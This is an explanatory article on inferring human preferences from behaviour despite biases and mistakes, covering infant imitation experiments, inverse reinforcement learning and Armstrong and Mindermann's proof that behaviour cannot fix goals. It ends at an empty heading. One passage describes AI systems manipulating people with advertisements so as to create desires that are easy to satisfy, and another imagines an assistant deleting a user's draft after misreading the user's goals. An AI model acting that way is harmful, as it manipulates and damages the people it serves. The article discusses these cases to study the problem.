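# Telling what a teacher wants from what a teacher does: separating human limitations from human values

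## What is the difference between what a teacher wants and what a teacher does?

A machine can learn what a person wants by watching them act, taking their corrections, or asking which of two results they prefer. In all three cases it learns from behaviour, which reflects both the person's goals and their limitations, such as false beliefs, biases, inattention or clumsy hands. A limitation can lead to a mistake, which is an action that serves the person's goals worse than another available action. To serve its teacher (the person whose actions or judgements it learns from), the machine has to tell the goals from the limitations. Economists and cognitive scientists also try to infer preferences from choices, and machine-learning researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1990s.

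*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work, because they know about the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Almost nobody would read the record literally, as showing that the student chose to lose sleep over the deadline and then chose to miss it. But people need their general knowledge of human behavior to reach that conclusion, because the dates fit other explanations equally well. Shah and colleagues mention one, that the student overestimated the work and actually wanted to finish even later.

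### Two experiments with small children

Adults make this kind of correction without noticing, and there is some evidence that children begin to make it before they can explain it. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-old children on five purpose-built toys. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. Ten children watched an adult perform the proper act on each toy three times. Another ten watched him try and fail, his hand slipping off the dumbbell or the stick landing beside the button. These children never saw him succeed, and he did not show by words or expression that he had failed. There were two control groups. One saw no demonstration, and the other saw the adult handle the toys for the same amount of time without attempting the act.

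Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen successful demonstrations. The rate was 24% for children who had seen no demonstration and 20% for those who had only seen the toy being handled. In a second experiment, with sixty children and the dumbbell alone, Meltzoff compared a person with a mechanical device whose pincers pulled at the toy and slipped off along the same path. Of the children who watched the person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device.

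Meltzoff concluded that toddlers already recognise the goal behind a person's movements. They did not simply ignore odd behaviour, since nine of the ten children in the handling group repeated at least one of the adult's pointless acts, such as pushing inward on the ends of a dumbbell that would not budge.

Later work has replicated the main result but cast doubt on its explanation. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, by Huang, Heyes and Charman, reports that Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated the result with 18-month-olds, though 12-month-olds seldom completed the failed acts. In their own first experiment, Huang and her colleagues tested forty 19-month-olds with replicas of the five toys and added a group that never saw the adult touch anything. A screen hid the action, so these infants saw only how each toy looked (or, for the buzzer, heard how it sounded) before and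 after. They produced the target act in 48% of trials, which was not statistically different from the 54% among infants who had watched failed attempts. Infants may therefore work out what to do from the toys themselves, without grasping anyone's intention. When the researchers counted only an infant's first action, the rate was 32% after failed attempts and 60% after full demonstrations, which is evidence against the idea that infants saw the goal at once. Pointless acts were also rare, at 6% of first actions in the handling group. But with only ten infants per group, the screened infants did not differ reliably from the handling group either, so the experiment cannot show how much the toys alone contribute. On both accounts, children use more than the adult's movements, drawing on an idea of either what people try to do or what objects are for.

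In the other experiment, the adult succeeds, but in a strange way. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) showed 27 infants an adult who lit a touch-sensitive lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Thirteen infants saw her do this with her hands free. The other 14 saw her complain of the cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants were given the lamp. The conference paper reports that 75% of the first group and 27% of the second used their heads. The version the three published in 2002 gives 69% and 21%, which match 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, repeats the 2002 percentages. Some of the infants who skipped the head action still remembered it. Of the eleven in the blanket group, six pointed at the adult, often smiling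 or giggling, before they used a hand.

The proposed explanation, "rational imitation", is that infants consider why the adult used her forehead. An adult whose hands are full has no better option, but an infant with free hands does. If the adult uses her forehead even though her hands are free, she must have a reason, so the act is worth copying.

About ten years later, other researchers proposed simpler explanations. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reproduced the gap, with 71% of infants copying the head action when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were busy. When another group first got used to the sight of the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, 73% copied her, even though her hands were just as busy. Beisert and colleagues argue that the blanket had distracted infants in the original version, and that the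 infants were not reasoning about hands. Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who leans forward steadies itself with both hands on the table, as the adult did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that Paulus's results allow other explanations.

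Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in imitation between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. Their samples were small (ten children saw visible hands in the first study), and the adult gave no cue, such as a complaint about the cold, to explain the blanket, which may matter. Király and colleagues, two of whom ran the original experiment, found the difference again when the adult looked at the infant and called its name, but not when the infant merely watched from across the room. They also conceded that their first account was close to unfalsifiable, since both copying and not copying counted as signs of rational evaluation. In their revised view, infants treat an act addressed to them as a lesson and use the adult's circumstances to work out which parts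 belong to the lesson.

So the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants reason about an adult's constraints, but it does make clear what such reasoning would need. In the theory that Király and colleagues build on, an observer relates the goal, the action and the constraints of the situation. Given any two of these, the observer can work out the third by assuming that people take the most efficient action open to them. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, holds that one-year-olds can do this without any notion of mental states. The inference depends entirely on the assumption of efficiency, which doesn't hold for the late student.

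### Policies, reward functions and planners

Machine learning expresses the same three-way relation mathematically. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The student's policy would specify, for every combination of days left and pages written, whether to work that evening or go out. It also covers situations that never came up, so it is a fuller record of behaviour than any observer gets. A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each situation s.

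A reward function, r(s, a), represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The student's might give 10 for submitting by the deadline and −1 for each night of lost sleep. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would find the evenings of work that bring the highest total reward. The student's planner halves every estimate of how long the writing will take, then plans sensibly from those estimates. Shah and colleagues write the relation as π = D(w, r), where π is the policy, D is the planner, and w describes the environment, including what each action leads to.

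A decomposition is a pair of planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy. The late paper has at least two decompositions: a planner that halves its time estimates with a reward for being on time, or a flawless planner with a reward for late nights and late papers. Both can predict the same evenings at the desk, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to determine which such pair is correct.

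Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. If a taxi driver with no passenger always takes the slower road along the river, the method may infer that the driver puts some value on the view. This inference requires assuming a planner, here one that knows both roads and picks the better one.

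Assuming a perfect planner is too strict, because a single slip would contradict it. Most methods therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of action a by the person's own reward function, including the value of what it makes possible later. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The higher the parameter β, the less often the person errs. Suppose an evening at the desk is worth 2 to the student and an evening out is worth 1. With β at 0, the student picks each half the time, so we can't learn anything about the values from the choices. With β at 1, the student works on 73% of evenings, and with β at 5, on more than 99%. As β grows very large, the probability of picking the best option approaches one.

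Only the differences between values matter, and β scales them. For two options, the odds of choosing the first over the second are exp(β(Q₁ − Q₂)). The formula therefore implies that people choose the better option more often, which is not always true. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose this person gives in on 95 days out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, so β times the difference in value equals the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9. For any positive β, the formula assigns smoking a higher value than abstaining. Lowering β, which amounts to calling the smoker more error-prone, increases the inferred difference, because a smaller β needs a larger difference in value to produce the same odds. The fitted model may therefore predict the smoker's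 behavior very well but be wrong about what the smoker wants.

### Copying the teacher or pursuing the goal

A learner can avoid this question by copying the teacher's policy directly, which requires neither a reward function nor a theory of mistakes. But the learner then copies the policy's flaws too. A system that learned to schedule work by copying the student would set aside two weeks for the next paper and miss that deadline as well. Copying can also produce poor behaviour when the teacher made no mistake. Pressing the lamp with the forehead was the best option for the adult in the blanket, but it is a poor method for anyone with free hands.

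A learner that knows its teacher's goal can do better than the teacher. If it knows that the student wants to submit on time, it can set aside five weeks or suggest a shorter paper. In the same way, Meltzoff's toddlers pulled apart a dumbbell after only seeing an adult try and fail. But the learner has to know which parts of the behaviour to ignore, and if it guesses wrong, it can do worse than if it had simply copied the teacher. Shah and colleagues describe one such guess, in which the learner blames the late nights on a habit of overvaluing the near future. It may then infer that the student enjoys writing into the night for its own sake, when the writing was only a means of getting the paper submitted. A capable assistant with that belief could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. An imitator would only have repeated a mistake the student already makes.

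### The limitations that matter

How badly a limitation misleads a learner depends largely on whether the errors it causes cancel out, as random slips do. When Meltzoff's adult missed the button, the stick landed to the left of it, then to the right, then too high. An observer who takes the middle of the three misses ends up near the button. Boltzmann rationality is a good model for such errors, which are rarer the worse they are and favour no particular wrong option.

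Lack of skill can look similar from outside, but it often causes errors in one direction. If a learner driver cuts every left turn, the average of those turns is still not a good left turn. In Meltzoff's data, only about half the children who saw a demonstration, failed or successful, managed to fit a plastic square over a peg. After watching the videotapes again, he attributed this to their limited dexterity. From the score alone, it would have seemed that they had not understood what to do with the toy.

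A teacher with false beliefs can act competently and still get the wrong result. Shah and colleagues simulate an overconfident agent on a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. The agent underestimates the chance of slipping and takes the shortest path to its reward, along the edge of a region of penalties. A learner that assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will conclude that it hardly minds the penalties. Short foresight can also mislead the learner. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby and never discovers the large one further off, so it seems to prefer the small one.

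People can't choose an option they don't notice. A shopper who buys the jam at eye level without seeing the jar on the bottom shelf hasn't rejected that jar, but the sales record would be the same if they had. Similarly, someone who compares two chatbot answers to help train the system may read only the first paragraph of each, and the recorded choice won't show that they never judged the rest.

Inconsistency over time is the hardest of these to classify. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose to wait for the larger sum, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this switch by dividing a reward's value by one plus its delay in days (or some multiple of the delay). At the time of the first choice, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so the larger sum is preferred.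 On the thirtieth day, they are worth 100 and 55. A fixed percentage discount per day could never produce the switch, because one extra day would reduce a reward's value by the same fraction at any distance. People who switch have acted on two opposed preferences, and a learner needs some basis beyond the two choices for treating either preference as the mistake.

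## Can behaviour alone reveal which actions were mistakes?

A learner that saw someone choose the $110 in advance and then take the $100 might still lack that basis after watching thousands of the person's other decisions and asking about them. In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the extreme case, a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical difficulties of gathering and processing data, but he judged that it was still wide open.

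The table is a complete policy, so it includes everything the person would say, since answering a question is also an action. The learner can look up how the late student would reply to "Did you mean to miss the deadline?" But the student might give that answer out of embarrassment or self-deception, and the table doesn't show which answers are sincere.

Christiano's main point is that predictive accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions fit the data more closely, but here the fit is already perfect, and a machine that acts for the student by consulting the table will still miss the next deadline. Only a model of the student's mistakes can show which entries to depart from. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair", though most methods reduce it to random noise around the best choice. Ordinary training can't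 produce it, because two accounts that divide the same table differently into goals and mistakes make the same predictions and so get the same score.

Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people's choices are close to rational. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks a full account of human imperfections would be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour, and cognitive science might eventually show that the question has no well-defined answer.

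### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty remains even with complete data. Like Christiano, they give the learner the person's whole policy. They also give it exact knowledge of the environment, so further observation would teach it nothing. Because the environment is fixed, a planner p needs only a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, to return a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π.

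Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. For example, someone who eats three meals a day could want to starve but have a planner that produces three meals a day regardless. So behaviour can't rule out any goal, though it does rule out planners that could not produce π from any reward function.

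A learner that works with probabilities runs into the same obstacle. To find out how well a goal R accounts for the behaviour, it has to sum over all the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is the probability of each planner before the learner sees any behaviour. Without it, the sum is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

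How much could a machine lose by acting on the wrong goal? Let V(m, R) be the total reward the machine can expect from following policy m when the true reward function is R, and let V\*(R) be the total for the best policy. The regret is the difference:

Reg(m, R) = V\*(R) − V(m, R)

Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This follows from adding the machine's regret under a reward function R to its regret under the negative, −R. The machine's own rewards cancel in the sum, because its reward under −R is the negative of its reward under R. The sum therefore equals the gap in reward between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

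Suppose a machine must choose coffee or tea for a person who values one at 1 and the other at −1, and it doesn't know which one the person prefers. If it always picks coffee and the person wanted tea, it does worse than the right choice by 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected value is 0, which is 1 less than the right choice would bring, whichever drink the person prefers. No other rule guarantees a smaller expected loss.

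Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017, for a machine that receives a corrupted reward signal. One of the NIPS reviewers (2018) thought that adapting it had taken little work and that the paper's real contribution was elsewhere. The bound also describes only the worst case. It gives no reason to think that the person's real goal is the one that causes the loss, and most of the goals it covers are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising results show that we can't set these absurd goals aside by preferring simple hypotheses, as scientists usually do under the principle of Occam's razor.

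### Three degenerate pairs and a cup of coffee

They begin with three planner-reward pairs that fit any person's behaviour. They call these pairs degenerate because each one only restates the behaviour in a different form.

The indifferent planner returns the person's policy π for every reward function, so we can pair it with a reward of zero for everything. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it returns π if the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it returns π if the reward function gives −1 instead of 1 to whatever the person does.

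Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea every morning. One morning, the person pours milk into the coffee without noticing that it has gone sour. The table below lists six pairs that fit this record, and what a machine would do if it chose the drink to maximise each reward.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better drink, but fails to notice sour milk | Coffee 1, tea 0, coffee with sour milk −1 | Serves coffee and throws out the sour milk |
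| Drinks coffee out of habit | Tea 1, any coffee 0 | Helps the person switch to tea |
| Indifferent: takes coffee regardless of the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to serve one drink rather than another |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Serves coffee daily, with sour milk on the day the milk is sour |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Serves anything except what the person would have taken |
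| Picks the worse drink, and fails to notice sour milk | Coffee −1, tea 0, coffee with sour milk 1 | Lets the milk go sour, then serves it in coffee |

All six predict every cup correctly. Most people would find the top row sensible, and the second row would be just as sensible for someone trying to give up caffeine. Maximising the greedy pair's reward amounts to copying the person, so the pair is harmless as long as the person makes no mistakes. It goes wrong only on the morning with the sour milk, when the person would have benefited from help.

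A learner can see too many mistakes as well as too few. In the discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, one reader points out that people who tried heroin would probably then behave as if they wanted it. A machine could infer that people who haven't tried it already want it, and that not trying it is a mistake.

The choice of pair matters even more when the machine can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the purchases that people really like the products. The purchases fit either shoppers who plan well and want the product or shoppers who never wanted it and whose planning the advertisement disrupted. Even if a machine assigns the first explanation a very low probability, manipulation may still be worthwhile for it, because it can choose which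 desire to create and pick one that is very easy to satisfy.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair also produces that policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than a billion bits, because otherwise adding the few bits needed to run the planner would give a shorter program for the policy.

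The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. The indifferent pair combines the billion-bit program with an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward function that is always zero. The greedy pair has one short routine that runs the billion-bit program and gives a reward of 1 to the action it returns, and another that looks for the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. These additions might come to a few hundred bits.

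A sensible pair can also be negated. If planner p and reward R are compatible with the policy, so are −p and −R, where −p treats every reward function as its opposite. The bottom row of the table is the top row negated in this way. Negating twice restores the original, so neither pair can take much longer to describe than the other. Simplicity therefore gives little basis for deciding whether a person wants something or its exact opposite.

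These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair has a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like flipping a sign or turning a policy into a reward function add at most a small number of bits, c. In any language that meets this requirement, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and a pair and its negative are within c bits of each other. The same NIPS reviewer, commenting on the submitted version, noted that c might be large in practice. Being within c bits of the shortest pair would then mean little, because the number of pairs in that range grows exponentially with c.

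Small differences in length can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the negated pair were three bits longer, R would be eight times as probable as −R, and a machine that maximised the probability-weighted average of the two would still pursue R. But the proposition limits only the size of the gap. Which pair is shorter can change from one reasonable language to another.

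### The part that remains a conjecture

The results so far are proven for any language that is reasonable in this sense. The proofs do not establish that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. It could also lie near the minimum, in which case simplicity would merely fail to pick it out. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is well above the minimum, so that a learner guided by simplicity would reject it, but they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. By a sensible pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational, and anyone who could define that precisely would probably have solved the problem.

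One argument is that human biases are detailed, and a sensible pair has to reproduce that detail. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to match the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify how much reward the mistake loses in every situation the person could face. This loss is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because it is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

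Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that this detail is not already present in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians systematically differed in how they explained the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which a common pattern of choices breaks a standard axiom of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it as well as about the person it describes. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule that leads from behaviour to goals and haven't found one, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as suggestive but not as proof.

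A good objection to these arguments is that they show only that the sensible pair is complicated. The policy is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest program that produces the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour stores the person's goals and runs a flawed planner on them. Because the degenerate pairs contain the policy, they would then have to contain the sensible pair too, which would make them slightly longer. A learner that looked for the shortest pair would find the right one. The fact that a decomposition contains more information than the policy doesn't refute this objection, because any particular way of producing the policy also does.

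One argument for the conjecture is that the sensible pair has to yield both the policy and a full account of the biases, so it must be longer than the policy by roughly the length of that account. This assumes that no short calculation leads from the policy to the biases, which is the point in dispute. A better reason to doubt that the shortest program is the sensible pair is that evolution had no need to store human goals separately from the machinery for pursuing them, so the shortest program for a person may not divide into a planner and a reward function at all. That makes the conjecture more likely than not, but nobody has proved it.

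Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists also explain one record, the history of the universe, by two hidden parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions. One degenerate pair that fits this record is an empty void at the start and a single law that lists everything that happened afterwards. Yet few people would conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

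Armstrong's post answers with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, though the choice makes no practical difference because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also fit every observation equally well, but a machine would throw out the sour milk if it acted on one and serve it if it acted on the other. Physicists do need the right division between laws and starting conditions to work out what would have happened under different conditions. But they can often create those conditions and observe the result. The table of a person's behaviour already includes every such experiment, and no entry shows what the person would have done with the same goals and no limitations.

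### Ambiguities that new environments can remove

Researchers knew about other ambiguities in inferring rewards long before this one, but those are less serious. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so a learner that can't tell the doubled rewards from the originals can still choose the best action.

It is more troublesome that a learner often can't tell which step in a sequence the person values. Imagine a commuter who turns left at the river every evening and arrives home. She may value being at home, or she may value turning left at the river. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods used in economics and machine learning, give a general recipe for the second kind of explanation. Set the reward for each action to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it,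 and the result will fit the behaviour perfectly. In fact, if a reward function r fits, so does every function of the form

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here h, called a potential, can assign any number to each situation, E[h(s′)] is its expected value in the next situation, and γ is the discount on the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to such a potential. This holds even when the teacher makes no systematic mistakes.

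A change of environment can settle such cases. If the city closes a bridge and turning left no longer leads home, a commuter who wants to be at home will turn right, while one who likes the left turn will still take it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

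That proof assumes that the learner knows the commuter's planner. If it doesn't, observing her behaviour after the closure won't rule out the degenerate pairs. If she turns right, the greedy pair will assign a reward of 1 to turning right when the bridge is closed, and the indifferent planner will return a right turn in that situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner knows the whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and the degenerate pairs still fit all of it. Economists have reached a similar conclusion about data on people's choices.

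When a teacher is neither perfect nor arbitrary, how much an observer can infer from behaviour depends on what it assumes about the teacher. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a teacher who is still learning the task and whose average loss shrinks towards zero with practice. From that assumption alone, an observer can generally infer only which action the teacher prefers in each situation, not how the other actions compare. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which worse actions are rarer in a known proportion, it can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes more generally that methods using behaviour alone can't avoid strong assumptions about how rewards turn into behaviour.

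### Other ways to measure simplicity

A short program can take a very long time to run, and a human brain has limited time, which suggests penalising slow pairs as well as long ones. The greedy pair would incur this penalty if its planner had to run the whole policy once for every available action to find which one earns the 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner can avoid this if it is allowed to read the reward function's program, because it can then recognise a program of the form "give 1 to whatever π returns" and run π only once. The indifferent pair already takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

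Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is already about as short as possible. Some people have suggested requiring the two to be of similar length. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of situations and the greedy pair in the other half. Banning the degenerate pairs by name has the same problem, because slightly altered pairs will take their place, and someone who keeps adding bans will end up specifying the sensible pair by hand.

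*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, changes the measure by scoring each possible goal on how short its description is and how well the person pursues it compared with randomly drawn policies. In the simplest version, a goal's weight halves with each extra bit of description and doubles each time the share of random policies that do better than the person at pursuing the goal halves. A bias then counts as a loss of competence, and the goal doesn't have to become more complicated to account for it.

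This gets rid of the degenerate pairs. When the reward is always zero, no policy does better than another, so the person shows no competence. Under the anti-greedy reward, the person performs as badly as possible. Under the greedy reward, the person performs perfectly, but that reward takes as long to describe as the whole policy, which cancels the advantage if the random draw also favours simple policies. However, the measure works only because it includes the assumption that people are fairly good at pursuing simple goals. The post concedes that this may be false, in which case the method would return a simple goal that the person doesn't endorse. For example, a daily smoker who wants to quit is much better at getting cigarettes than at giving them up.

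### Looking inside the person

Since the theorems are about behaviour, a learner might do better by examining what produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and believe, based on his manner, that she will lose. Calling fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

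Now suppose that Alice is a program whose code you can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two versions behave identically in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which one wants the money. So evidence from inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well.

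This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. A programmer chose that label. Neurons have no labels, so somebody studying Alice's brain would have to decide which activity counts as an estimate and which as a desire, even with a complete wiring diagram. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, expects that any quantity easily extracted from a person's policy will usually be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. If a simple quantity consisted of preferences alone, separating them from beliefs and biases would have been easy.

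### What people assume about each other

People work out each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the proof that behaviour and simplicity alone can't reveal goals applies to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example would be the assumption of efficiency that may guide one-year-olds when they watch an adult light a lamp. Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that people are at least weakly rational, that anchoring is a bias, and that people often fail to think of actions they have never seen.

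In the coffee example, one assumption of this kind is that nobody wants sour milk in their coffee. If that is true, pouring it in was a mistake, which rules out both the greedy pair and the bottom row of the table. We would need a further assumption about habits to tell whether the person would rather be drinking tea.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to how many such assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic answer, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the machine forms roughly the right categories from them. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, all that writing is just more human behaviour to predict. The machine could predict that a psychologist would write a certain sentence about overconfidence, but it would have no reason to treat the sentence as true.

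The pessimistic answer is that biases and preferences are too mixed together for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is more like a taste, such as a liking for sweet things, than like racial prejudice or hindsight bias. A machine that had learned to recognise some biases might classify others as preferences, and it would go wrong in cases the labelled examples didn't cover. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the problem would lie in the categories. The machine also couldn't just borrow the human ability to read other people, because it would first have to find that ability among everything else the brain does. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which answer is right, and the theorems are compatible with both.

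In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. An observer who takes Dennett's stance can correct it when a prediction turns out wrong. Behaviour can't correct an observer who ascribes preferences in order to satisfy them, because all the compatible pairs predict it equally well.

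Some normative assumptions are so plausible that nobody would dispute them. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Because the researchers fixed this goal in advance and put some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, they could use the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances.

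## How can goals, false beliefs and biases be inferred together?

The tennis researchers could fix the goal in advance because the rules of tennis supply it. When someone walks across town to get lunch, an observer knows neither what the person would most like to eat nor what the person believes about the restaurants, and has to infer both from the same walk. The usual method starts with a program that takes a person's goals and limitations as inputs and returns the actions such a person would probably take. The learner then reasons backwards from the observed actions with Bayes' rule:

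P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

Here θ is a description of a person's reward function and limitations. The prior, P(θ), is how plausible that description is before the learner sees any behaviour. The likelihood, P(actions | θ), is the probability that a person who fits the description would take the observed actions. The product of the two is proportional to the posterior, which ranks descriptions by how plausible they are given the actions.

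Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here. The program and the prior contain the normative assumptions. For example, the learner can't infer the indifferent planner because nobody wrote it into the program.

In the simplest version, the only limitation the learner infers along with the reward is the size of the person's random errors. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann formula in random mazes and other small environments and inferred β and the reward function together. A machine that acted on the inferred reward did better by the agent's own standards than the agent had, even when the agent was already close to optimal. Errors that recur in the same direction are harder to handle because the program has to describe their cause.

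### Alice and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues wrote such a program for people who have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. What the person does also depends on what they expect to do later. A naive planner assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that its preferences will change and plans around that.

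The difference shows up in a small grid world with restaurants. Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but the path passes a donut shop and she ends up eating there. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that k is 1, that a donut is worth 10 when Alice eats it and −8 one step later, and that lunch at the café is worth 8. At the start, the café is eight steps away and the nearest donut shop, which is not the one on her path, is five steps away. The café is worth 8/9, or about 0.89, and the donut 10/6 − 8/7, or about 0.52, so she sets out for the café. Later, she is one step from the second donut shop and three steps from the café. The donut is now worth 10/2 − 8/3, or about 2.3, and the café 8/4, or 2, so she goes in for the donut.

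Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She foresees that she would stop for a donut on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop. If the longer route has ten steps, the café is worth 8/11, or about 0.73, from where she starts, which is still more than either donut shop is worth from there.

Suppose an observer sees only Alice's path. A perfect planner would not take it, whichever place she preferred, since someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. Either Alice's errors are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, then with the numbers above, the café must be worth between about 4.7 and 9.3 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. The donut is worth only 2 in total, so the observer can conclude that Alice values the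 café more, even though she ate the donut. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a similar result, with the café's value higher than the donut shop's but not much higher.

### When beliefs are uncertain too

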